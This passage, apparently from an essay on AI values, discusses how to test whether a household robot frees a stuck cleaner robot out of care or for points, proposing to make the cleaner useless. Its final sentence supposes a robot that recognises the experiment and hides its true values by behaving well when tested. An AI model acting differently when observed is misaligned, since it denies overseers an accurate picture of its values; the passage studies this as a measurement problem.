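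No experiments have tested the proposal yet, and it would be hard to tell care from self-interest in the household example. The main robot earns more points by freeing the stuck cleaner, because the floor then gets cleaner. In a better test, researchers could let the main robot rely on the cleaner for a few weeks, then make the cleaner useless so that helping it only wasted time. A robot that still freed the cleaner would be acting more like a pet owner, while one that left it stuck would be acting more like a farmer who no longer needs an animal's labor.

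Even then, a robot that recognised the experiment could hide how it really values useless things by rescuing the cleaner every time and giving up a few points.
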